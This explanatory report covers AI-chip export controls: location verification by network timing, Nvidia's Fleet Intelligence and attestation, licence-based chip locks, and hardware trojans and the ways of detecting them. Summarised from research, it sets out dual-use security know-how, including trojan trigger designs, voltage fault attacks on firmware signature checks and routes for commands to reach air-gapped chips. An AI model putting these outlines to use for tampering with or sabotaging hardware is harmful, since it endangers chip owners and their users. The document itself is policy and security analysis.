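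An error of 80 km doesn't matter when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shenzhen. It matters more near a restricted country, and *Location Verification for AI Chips* says Taiwan and South Korea need especially dense landmarks. The paper says results will probably be less precise inside China, where the national firewall and network layout may lengthen delays. It describes this as acceptable because the aim is to confirm that chips are still in permitted countries. A reading accurate to 80 km would also be of little use for finding a particular building in China.

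The method is affordable. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and a worldwide landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Limited coverage is a bigger problem. A chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method can't track it through ports and warehouses, where much of the smuggling happens. Even a perfect location reading would not show who was using the chip, since a customer in Beijing could remotely use one in Malaysia.

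### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location tool grew out of a service for monitoring the health of data centres. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had privately shown customers software that could indicate which country a chip was running in. Installing it would be optional. According to TechInformed's summary of the report, the software would estimate location partly from how long a chip took to communicate with Nvidia-run servers.

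Nvidia publicly described the service that month as a way to watch for overheating, power surges and failing parts. It said the software could not modify a GPU's configuration or operation, and it expanded its earlier denial of kill switches and backdoors to include "hardware tracking technology". The software could still estimate a chip's location without contradicting that denial, because the customer installs the software and the estimate comes from network timing.

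Fleet Intelligence became generally available for free in 2026. The owner installs an agent, a small background program, on each server. Nvidia says the agent is read-only and collects only technical readings on matters such as power, temperature, workload, memory errors and network links. The agent sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the owner can view them on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so owners can check what it collects.

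Alongside the readings, the service can carry out attestation:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds each firmware release, and reports a pass or a fail.

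Fleet Intelligence repeats this daily or whenever the owner asks. The signed measurements identify the chip and its firmware but don't include a location, which has to come from the timing of messages. Nvidia's launch post doesn't explain how the service measures location or how accurately.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor three generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H20s and H200s sold to China are Hopper chips. The limit seems to come from the service rather than the chips. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a set of Hopper GPUs passing attestation with other Nvidia software, and Intel (2026) lists the Hopper-generation H100 among the chips its own attestation service supports. Nvidia could presumably add Hopper attestation to Fleet Intelligence later. Until then, Fleet Intelligence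 has to identify Hopper chips from unsigned readings, which pass through a server that the owner controls.

Nvidia made the service a condition of business in stages. It first told cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The requirement of 30 November 2026 then covered neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement gave no starting date, list of chips or penalty for refusing, and did not say whether American officials would receive location data outside audits.

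At least one American supplier with customers in Malaysia would accept a requirement to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool in return for easier approvals. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts said that if promising to use the tool helped his customers get chips, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

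The requirement covers few chips inside China. Read literally, "non-US Neocloud providers" includes Chinese companies that rent out GPUs. The phrase probably doesn't include ByteDance or Tencent, whose businesses go far beyond renting out chips, and it clearly leaves out universities and state engineering groups that run chips for themselves. The requirement also misses smuggled chips, since nobody who bought banned chips would install a program that reports them to Nvidia.

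The tool is more useful for detecting that chips are missing from the country they were exported to. If a company in Malaysia bought 5,000 Blackwell chips and only 3,000 of them report from there, Nvidia and BIS have a reason to ask about the other 2,000. The tool could not show that the missing chips had gone to China, nor could it affect how they worked there.

### Inspections and hidden trackers

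The traditional way to locate a chip is to send inspectors to the data centre to compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but slow and expensive, and BIS has few people to do it. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, for greater certainty, using attestation to verify the identity of a powered-on chip.

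Inspection by video is cheaper, but AI can now generate convincing fake footage, so the inspector would have to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. Another proposal is to pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. Data centres already remove faulty chips routinely, and one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs each year.

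None of this would work well in China without Beijing's consent. American officials can't inspect a Chinese data centre at will, and a company there could ignore a request to return a chip, though it might lose future supplies if it did.

In August 2025, two weeks after China's regulator summoned Nvidia, Reuters reported that US authorities had also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carried the report, attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the server trade also knew of trackers in shipments from companies such as Dell and Super Micro, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Some trackers were as big as a smartphone and others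 much smaller (Fortune, 2025). They were usually in the packaging but sometimes inside the servers, according to Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025).

American investigators have used trackers like these on other goods for decades, and Reuters said they were used only on selected shipments under investigation. Reuters could not establish how often chips had been tracked this way or when the practice began. The trackers were separate devices added to a box or a server, and there is no suggestion that they could affect the chips.

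Even so, the report gives Chinese buyers some reason for concern. It indicates that American authorities, or people working with them, have managed to hide electronics in servers during shipment. Anyone who can do that could in principle add something more harmful than a tracker. A buyer who opens the server has a fair chance of finding an added device, but a much smaller chance of finding a change to the chip itself.

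### From locating a chip to disabling it

A location check estimates where a chip is, and someone then has to decide how to respond. BIS might open an investigation, or Nvidia might refuse to sell the owner more chips. To disable the chip as well, its designer would have to add firmware that acts on the result, for example by slowing the chip when it appears to be in a forbidden country. This is often called geofencing. AI Frontiers says making geofencing secure may require more extensive changes to the chips than location checks do.

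A geofence would use the same key and landmarks as a location check, so a chip with a working check is somewhat closer to having a remote lock. *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes slowing or deactivating chips as a possible later addition, to encourage owners to cooperate. The paper would allow this only after thorough testing of the checks, and says it might need tamper-resistant hardware in future chips. A wrong reading would do more harm with a geofence, because it could stop a cluster in the middle of a training run instead of just leading to awkward questions for the owner.

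When the owner unplugs the network cable, the landmarks stop getting replies, but the chip keeps working unless its firmware requires a recent successful location check to run.

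## How a seller could openly lock or slow a chip

Firmware that requires a recent location check is one version of a broader scheme in which a chip works only while it holds a current licence. This licence is a small signed file that the chip reads, and is separate from the export licence that lets the seller ship the chip. Engineers call the scheme offline licensing because the file can reach the chip without an internet connection. The issuer could make the licence depend on the chip's location, an inspection of the data centre, or any other condition it chose.

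No company appears to sell an AI chip with such a lock, and Nvidia denies having built one. But researchers have published several designs since January 2024. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*, an account of a Washington conference, lists periodically renewed licences among the proposals made there. In all the designs, the buyer knows about the lock.

### How a licence runs out

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version. A regulator holds a secret signing key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Each licence states an allowance in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), along with its own number and the identity of a single chip. The process then runs as follows:

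1. When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a licence.
2. It confirms that the licence names this particular chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. It permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a counter.
4. It works normally while the counter falls with every clock cycle.
5. At zero it stops and checks for another licence. If there isn't one, it displays an error message and does no more calculations.

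The chip's identity prevents an owner from copying one licence onto thousands of chips, and the rising number prevents the owner from reusing it on the same chip. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, close to an H100's normal speed.

A chip loses any remaining allowance when it loses power. Saving the allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't, and Petrie did not want to assume that existing chips have such memory.

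An expired licence could also slow a chip without stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, divided licensing into licences, meters and throttling, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp also co-wrote. The meter could count running time, energy, calculations or data moved to and from memory. Throttling could restrict only memory transfers, so the chip would still calculate quickly but spend most of its time waiting for data. The RAND team also proposed a "fixed set", in which chips exchange data at full speed only with a few designated partners. An owner could then run a small cluster normally but couldn't combine thousands of chips to train a large model.

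### Withholding a licence

A chip's owner could block a command to stop, because the owner controls every route by which it could reach the chip. If the chip needs a licence that expires, the issuer can disable it by not renewing the licence. An owner who cuts the network cable only loses one way of receiving the next licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call expiring licences the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

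Closed data centres could use the scheme too. Their staff could email a list of chip identities to the regulator and carry the licences in on a storage device. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also suggest a data diode, a one-way link that would let licences in but no data out.

Suppose a data centre has 9,000 chips, and each chip needs a new licence every 90 days. The issuer has spread the renewals evenly, so 100 licences expire each day. If the issuer then stops renewing licences, the share of chips still running after t days is 1 − t/90.

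| Days after renewals stop | Chips still running | Servers with all eight chips running, if expiry dates are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 (100%) | 1,125 |
| 30 | 6,000 (67%) | about 44 |
| 60 | 3,000 (33%) | probably none |
| 90 | 0 | 0 |

The last column falls much faster because a server is complete only if none of its eight licences has expired. After 30 days, the chance that a server is still complete is (2/3)^8, or about 4%. Staff could regroup the working chips to fill 750 servers, but this would take a lot of labour. If the issuer instead gave every chip the same expiry date, the whole cluster would run at full strength until that day and then stop all at once.

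The example assumes that the chips run continuously and that the owner has no spare licences. One spare 90-day licence for each chip would postpone the first losses by 90 days. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more licences only after attestation that a chip has used its old ones. If the allowance counts clock cycles, an owner could also make it last longer by leaving chips idle. But a power cut would erase the remaining allowances in Petrie's design, so any chip without a spare licence would not restart.

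### What firmware could do on existing chips

Petrie's 2024 design needs three features: a firmware signature check at start-up, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and a small amount of memory that the owner can't alter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 suggests that the chip has all three. The H20 belongs to the same generation and may have them too, although Foster's question about a debug mode would apply to both.

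It is less clear whether chips have enough protected memory. Petrie thought a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, each of which could record one licence. 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences, or about 25 years with 90-day licences. But every restart would use up another licence, and chips in large clusters restart often.

Petrie estimated that a prototype would take about three months and a more robust version about six, and that the lock could be in use within a year. A firmware update could add the lock to chips already sold, but the owner would have to install it. He suggested making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. A Chinese data centre that already has H20s could decline and keep its old firmware. Once an owner installs the update, the protection against older firmware prevents them from going back.

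A firmware lock would also be vulnerable to an owner with a good laboratory. In one common attack, described by Petrie and Aarne, the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can then accept the altered firmware. Petrie argues that such physical attacks could require expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable for smugglers, but a government could afford the equipment and wouldn't need to hide the work.

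For this reason, advocates of firmware locks mostly present them as a way to discourage smuggling. CNAS proposed them as an extra precaution for planned exports to places where diversion is likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends periodic authorisation through firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but concedes that the security would be imperfect.

### Locks that need new hardware

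A lock that could withstand a determined government would probably require new hardware. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or licence was out of date. Designers would first make tampering visible to inspectors and later try to make it impossible. CNAS thought designers could build on features chips already have, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that Nvidia's leading chips have a general-purpose control processor and no dedicated hardware security module. One expert interviewed for that paper said researchers had broken every such module they obtained.

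The flexible guarantee proposals from Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors put the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure. The processor handles all traffic between the chip and the outside world. It could just report how the owner uses the chip, or also enforce rules, including a licence requirement. Under one suggestion, it might block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

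Existing chips could get a weaker version through new firmware or added parts, perhaps by adapting the component that connects a server to the network. The fully integrated version would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work until chips with the system displaced older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, this would happen between about September 2030 and late 2034.

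In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny locks throughout the chip. Each would control a simple but essential function, such as which way data travels at a junction, and would stop that function when its own allowance ran out. To renew the allowance, each lock would generate a random number, and the new licence would work only with that number. To bypass the system, an attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits beside them.

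Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The locks would contain only public keys, so a laboratory would have no secret to extract. But the chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each licence renewal, and the operator of a secretive data centre might not allow that. A design flaw in the locks could also shut down chips whose owners had valid licences.

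Petrie mainly aimed to defeat a covert private project with a budget of about $1 billion. He treated a government openly attacking chips in its own possession as a harder case, so even this design might not hold against China.

### Limits on the issuer

Most of these security features protect the lock from the chip's owner, but the owner worries that the issuer will refuse a licence for political reasons. CNAS does little to address this. It would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences, and its safeguards are mainly about privacy and finding security flaws. It also considers it an advantage that governments could require the features now and leave them unused until a new threat appeared. A buyer in China would see an unused feature of this kind as a kill switch that could be activated later.

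*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats how to issue licences as mainly a question for policymakers, though it encourages engineers to develop systems in which several parties issue them. In a 2024 paper, Petrie proposes that chip makers not decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. To guard against a stolen key, he suggests having several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, sign each licence.

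The flexible guarantee papers propose the strongest limits on the issuer. If n governments hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, n − k + 1 governments must refuse to sign to stop the chip, and a thief needs k keys to unlock it. With five governments and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. If all five signatures were required, any one government could stop the chip. If one signature were enough, all five governments would have to refuse, but a thief would need only one key.

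If one signature were enough and Beijing held a key, Washington couldn't lock China's chips. That would reassure Chinese buyers but defeat the purpose of an American export lock. Requiring signatures from both governments would give each a veto. Petrie and Aarne would also require the same threshold of signatures for firmware updates, because a company that could sign firmware by itself could change the licensing rules.

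Another safeguard is a minimum level of function that no issuer can ever withdraw, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a licence might still run at reduced speed, work in small clusters, or run AI models that governments had already approved as safe. The minimum is hard to set because a generous one would weaken the lock and a very low one would hardly help the owner. Engineers also couldn't reliably fix a security hole in the minimum later, because owners could refuse the update.

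The paper also proposes keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The issuer could make a chip stop but not make it destroy itself. The design would be open source so that outsiders could check this. The paper acknowledges that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be badly abused.

### Locks that companies have already used

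In February 2021, during a graphics card shortage, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and its firmware would keep people from removing the limit. The next month it accidentally published a test driver without the limiter, and miners began using it. Nvidia put limiters on more cards, but by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had released software that restored full mining speed on most of them.

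The mining limiter showed that a seller can slow a chip for one purpose while leaving it fast for others, and that a seller's own mistake can defeat a lock without anyone breaking a signature. Petrie warns that licences carry the same danger, because if a maker signs one flawed firmware release, owners who stay on it could exploit the flaw indefinitely. He thinks a licence lock would probably be simpler than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing.

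Nvidia's virtual GPU software is closer to offline licensing. It lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a GPU. Each machine borrows a licence from a licence server for a limited time and has to renew it. Without a licence, a virtual GPU runs at full speed for a short period and then slows down, and after a day graphics slow to a few frames a second. Nvidia therefore already runs renewable licences and gradual throttling for business customers. But these controls are mostly in software, and in 2021 programmers released a tool that unlocked the virtual GPU feature on some consumer cards where Nvidia had not enabled it. A government's engineers could presumably do at least as well against a software lock.

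Intel has tried selling features that were built into its processors but switched off. In 2010 it offered a $50 code that unlocked extra memory and speed in a cheap desktop processor, but dropped the scheme the following year. Its later On Demand programme sells licences for extra functions in data-centre processors. These schemes show that signed activation of particular chips is practical in ordinary commerce. They are weaker evidence that a lock would withstand attack, because the processor works without the extras and few buyers would spend much on stealing them. Once a feature is permanently activated, the seller also can't use it as leverage over the customer.

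Nvidia and Intel used these locks to charge different customers different prices or to steer products towards particular buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that chip makers might want stronger controls for the same reason, such as to stop customers from building AI clusters out of cheaper gaming chips. A seller could therefore have a commercial reason to lock a chip even if no government asked for it.

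### More exports and more risk

The main argument for an open lock is that it could allow more exports. The RAND team said it wanted to find technical features that would exempt chips from export controls. CNAS (2024) later proposed that the Commerce Department list security features that would protect exported chips from new restrictions. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that blanket bans push buyers towards foreign alternatives and do nothing about chips already smuggled. A lock could make a stolen or smuggled chip useless when its licence ran out.

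Trading looser export controls for locked chips depends on Washington trusting the lock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says officials might need extremely high confidence in locks before relaxing existing controls. It considers it more feasible to use locks to avoid extending the controls to more countries. A firmware lock might therefore help a buyer in Malaysia, where the main concern is diversion, but would be a weak basis for selling stronger chips to China.

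The main argument against such a switch, made by Reber, is that covering every chip creates a single point of failure. How much damage a thief could do depends on which key they stole. With the licence-signing key, they could issue unlimited licences and unlock every smuggled chip, but they couldn't stop anyone else's chips, because the legitimate issuer could keep supplying licences.

Destroying every copy of the licence key would be worse for customers, since their chips would stop permanently when their allowances ran out. An attack on the service that issues licences could stop the chips temporarily. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, making licences last for days, and planning to deliver them by satellite or on storage devices in an emergency. It also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips. If ten equal batches each had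 their own key, the theft of one key would affect a tenth of the chips.

The firmware-signing key is the one that most clearly endangers every customer. A thief could use it to sign firmware that damages chips or accepts only the thief's licences, but would still have to get that firmware installed. This danger already exists without licensing. Compulsory updates every three months would increase it by giving a thief regular opportunities to get malicious firmware installed. The power to disable a rival's chips would also give foreign intelligence services another reason to try to steal the key.

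Companies sometimes lose signing keys. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the mining limiter. The group leaked two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. The leaked certificates did not allow anyone to sign GPU firmware.

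Recovering from the theft of a licence key would also be difficult. Under Petrie's firmware design, the chip maker could issue an update with a new public key, but an owner using forged licences would have no reason to install it. His 2025 design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits, so replacing the key could mean replacing the chip.

Even if a lock were well protected, the buyer would still wonder whether the chip had others. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to check a chip's integrity from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

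## Hidden switches and exploitable flaws, and whether a buyer can find them

A buyer can refuse a chip over a licence lock it knows about, but not over a hidden switch, and it may not know what to look for. A hidden switch built into the circuits is a hardware trojan. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014) that nobody had yet reported one in practice. There still seems to be no confirmed case in an AI chip, so most of the evidence comes from trojans that researchers built.

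### Trojans that researchers have built

A hardware trojan has two parts, a trigger and a payload (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, *A2*, 2016). The trigger detects a rare condition, and the payload then does the harm. A payload that stops a chip can be tiny, because a single gate (a basic unit of logic, made of a few transistors) can hold a vital signal at the wrong value. The trigger is harder to design because it has to stay inactive through factory tests and years of normal work, and then activate when the attacker chooses. Without a trigger, a shutdown circuit would disable the chip from the start, and the factory would throw it away.

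In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues added a trojan to an open-source processor that could run Linux. Its trigger was a sequence of bytes in an unsolicited network packet. The operating system inspected the packet before discarding it, which brought the bytes into the processor. The added circuit recognised them and loaded hidden instructions that let the attacker log in to any account. The trojan added 1,341 gates, or 0.08% of the processor's logic. At about four transistors a gate, that would be roughly one in 15 million of the transistors in Nvidia's H100. King and colleagues considered it easy by comparison to make a chip fail after a set time, such as two years of operation.

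Yang and colleagues needed only one extra gate, containing a capacitor that stores a little charge each time a chosen wire in the processor switches. The charge leaks away unless the wire keeps switching quickly. Ordinary software rarely uses that wire, but a specially written program can switch it fast enough to fill the capacitor. This triggers the payload, which gives the program full control of the processor. They had the chip manufactured, and the attack worked on all ten samples they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. None of the five ordinary test programs they ran set it off.

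Becker and colleagues created a trojan by altering the dopants (the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts) in some existing transistors, without adding any gates. Every layer of wiring still looked normal. They used this method to weaken a random number generator derived from one of Intel's. The method is a poor way to build a kill switch because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it leaves little room for an elaborate trigger, so ordinary tests are more likely to expose the trojan.

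All three teams worked on circuits far simpler than a modern GPU. Yang and colleagues also assumed an honest designer and a dishonest factory, whereas Chinese officials mainly suspect the American designer or its government. A dishonest designer would mainly have to keep its own engineers quiet. Otherwise its job would be easier than the factory's, because it knows what every part of the circuit does, doesn't have to fit a trojan into leftover space, and can describe the extra circuit in its records as something harmless.

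### How a command could reach an isolated chip

Data centres that do sensitive work may keep their servers off all outside networks. This blocks some ways of triggering a hidden switch but not others.

| Route | Does isolation block it? | Main difficulty for the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Network message | Yes, if the isolation is complete | The message has to get through the server to the chip |
| Firmware or driver update | Only if staff stop bringing updates in | The owner can delay and test updates |
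| Data that the chip processes | Partly | The data may change form on the way |
| Timer | No | The sender has to choose the date in advance |

A network packet that worked on King's processor might not work on a GPU. The server's main processor inspects incoming packets, and they normally never reach the GPU. In large clusters, network cards can write data directly into the GPU's memory, but those cards usually serve only the cluster's internal network. An outside command would probably have to reach the GPU through another part of the server, such as a compromised driver or management controller. Filtering packets on the server itself might not be enough, since King's trojan responded to a packet that the operating system discarded. The owner would have to block the packet on separate equipment before it reached the server.

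Updates can get into an isolated data centre because staff carry them in. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably got into a similarly isolated site on USB sticks. A malicious update from the chip's designer would carry a genuine signature, so the root of trust would accept it. Staff can try each release on a few machines first, but a release with a delayed trigger would pass that test. They can also stop updating, but then old security flaws would remain and they would get no new features.

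Ordinary data could also carry a trigger. King and colleagues suggested that a machine without a network connection could receive one from a USB stick, because the operating system has to read the stick's first block. AI developers bring in far more outside data than that, much of it from public web pages where anyone can publish. One commenter on Schneier's blog post imagined a chip that shuts down when it processes particular training data. But developers filter text, convert it into numbers and shuffle it before training, so an attacker could not be confident that a long pattern would reach the chip intact.

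Renting the chip would be more reliable, because customers of a commercial cloud service can run their own programs on a GPU, and Yang's trojan needed only a program. An attacker could rent a GPU from a Chinese cloud company, but not one in a closed military cluster.

A trigger in public data could also hit the wrong chips. American companies train models on H200s too, often using the same web pages as their Chinese competitors. Washington would need a version of the trojan that existed only in the chips sent to China.

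Isolating a chip does not protect it from a trojan triggered by a timer. Like a licence counter, the timer could lose its count in a power cut, so the trojan would need permanent memory or a clock that the owner can't reset. A buyer could run a few chips for longer hours than the rest as an early warning. Those chips would fail first if the trojan counted hours of use, but the method would give no warning of a trojan set to a calendar date, because all the chips would fail together.

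Another of Schneier's commenters suggested a chip that detects the lack of a connection and quietly fails a few years later, as if an undisclosed licence had expired. Short tests would miss this. But American government agencies also isolate some of their computers, and those would fail too if they used the same type of chip.

Complete isolation would seriously hinder an attacker who wants to stop a rival's chips during a particular crisis, because the attacker could not bring a timer forward when the crisis starts or cancel it if relations improve.

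### Testing chips and measuring their power

The simplest way to look for a trojan is to run the chip and see whether it misbehaves. This works well for faults that appear often but badly for triggers designed to be rare. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities, and a chip that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in three weeks. With a 128-bit trigger, the same cluster would need about 10^18 years. The buyer would also have to guess which part of the chip checks for the number.

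Power measurement can reveal a trojan without setting it off, because extra circuits use electricity. Yang and colleagues say the method works best on large trojans in simple circuits, when the tester has a clean chip for comparison. Their own trigger drew at most about half a microwatt, while the processor drew between 16 and 24 milliwatts running programs, and the measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts regardless of the trigger. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and a trigger that size would use less than a billionth of that.

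Neither method can show that a chip is clean. They are more useful for catching crude tampering, such as an added transmitter, or for spotting a chip that differs from the others in its batch.

### Photographing the silicon

A laboratory can also take the chip apart and look at its circuits. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on real chips from four manufacturing generations. Engineers label these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, which have finer details.

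The red team prepared ten changes for each chip, adding some cells and replacing others. A cell is a small ready-made block of transistors that does one logical job. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because nobody could alter the finished chips. The blue team didn't know where the changes were. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

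| Chip generation | Total cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, which together affected about 0.001% of the cells. This is impressive, but all three misses were in the newest generation. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms, and Puschner and colleagues expected cleaner images and better software to help.

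Better software found all of the original changes in the same images. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. But the red team had chosen its replacement cells at random, and a skilled attacker would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of 28 nm cells that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. Most of the closest matches were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

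They then showed on a complete 28 nm chip layout that swapping two such cells would make a processor treat every program as fully trusted. They did not manufacture this chip. The swap had no trigger, and they say adding one would require considerably more replacements, so their result doesn't show that a whole kill switch could escape notice this way.

A different kind of imaging might distinguish some of the lookalike cells. After Becker's team proposed its dopant trojan, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope or an ion beam can reveal dopants after all. Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging an entire chip this way to be expensive and difficult. They recommend that designers avoid lookalike cells, but a foreign buyer of finished chips can't arrange that.

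An AI chip would be much harder to check than any of these test chips. At 28 nm, Puschner's team photographed 0.96 square millimetres in 36 hours. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same rate would need about three and a half years. The H100 also comes from a far more advanced generation, whose finer details need sharper images. A state could buy faster microscopes and run many at once, but it would still have to deal with false alarms. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, there would be about 245,000 for every billion cells, and an H100 probably has several billion cells.

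The process also destroys the chip. If the designer had put a trojan in every H20, the buyer would have to destroy only one chip to examine a sample containing it. If someone had tampered with only 1% of a shipment, the buyer would have to take apart 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of including a bad one.

### Why a buyer without the design is worse off

Puschner's blue team looked for differences between a chip and its design. A Chinese buyer of H20s presumably doesn't have Nvidia's design files. It can compare H20s with each other, which might expose tampering with part of a shipment but would not expose a trojan that every H20 shares.

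To find a trojan present in every chip, the buyer would have to photograph all the layers, reconstruct the circuit, and work out what each part is for. Finding a part with no obvious purpose would prove little, because modern chips contain many circuits for factory testing, along with spare or disabled units. The H100, for example, has 144 main processing units on its silicon but uses at most 132, because Nvidia leaves room for manufacturing defects.

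The design files would be of limited help to a buyer who distrusts the designer. A trojan included by the designer would appear in both the files and the chip, so the two would match. Puschner's method can't detect such a trojan because it assumes that the design is trustworthy. Dorschel and colleagues write that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unrestricted control over manufacturing.

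Honest designers can make it harder for a factory to add a trojan, for instance by leaving fewer gaps in the layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to secure layouts against three attackers, and concludes that such defences urgently need to improve.

Firmware is probably a better place for a buyer to start, because it is cheaper to examine than silicon and engineers can compare each new release with the last. Nvidia has published the source code for part of its Linux driver since 2022, but much of the control software runs on the GPU as closed firmware. Buyers can study the machine code of any firmware that isn't encrypted, but the work is slow and a lock can look like an ordinary error check.

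### The disputed backdoor in an Actel chip

In one well-known case, outside researchers found a hidden function in a commercial chip without the manufacturer's help. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip that customers can configure to act as many different circuits. The American company Actel designed the chip and was later bought by Microsemi, another American company.

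Skorobogatov, of the University of Cambridge, and Woods, of Quo Vadis Labs in London, sent commands to the chip's debugging port and found some undocumented ones protected by a secret key. They extracted the key by measuring faint signals that the chip gave off as it worked. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that anyone with the key could read the customer's configuration, reprogram the chip or permanently damage it. The function was in the silicon, so no update could remove it.

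After a draft of the paper leaked in May 2012, reports spread that Chinese manufacturers had planted a backdoor in American military chips. The security researcher Robert Graham rejected this in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012). He accepted that a backdoor existed but thought it was probably a debugging function. Chips need such functions before they go on sale, and removing one afterwards can mean an expensive redesign. He saw no evidence that anyone in China had added it or that anyone had meant harm. Skorobogatov denied having blamed China, though his warning letter to governments had pointed out that the chip was made there.

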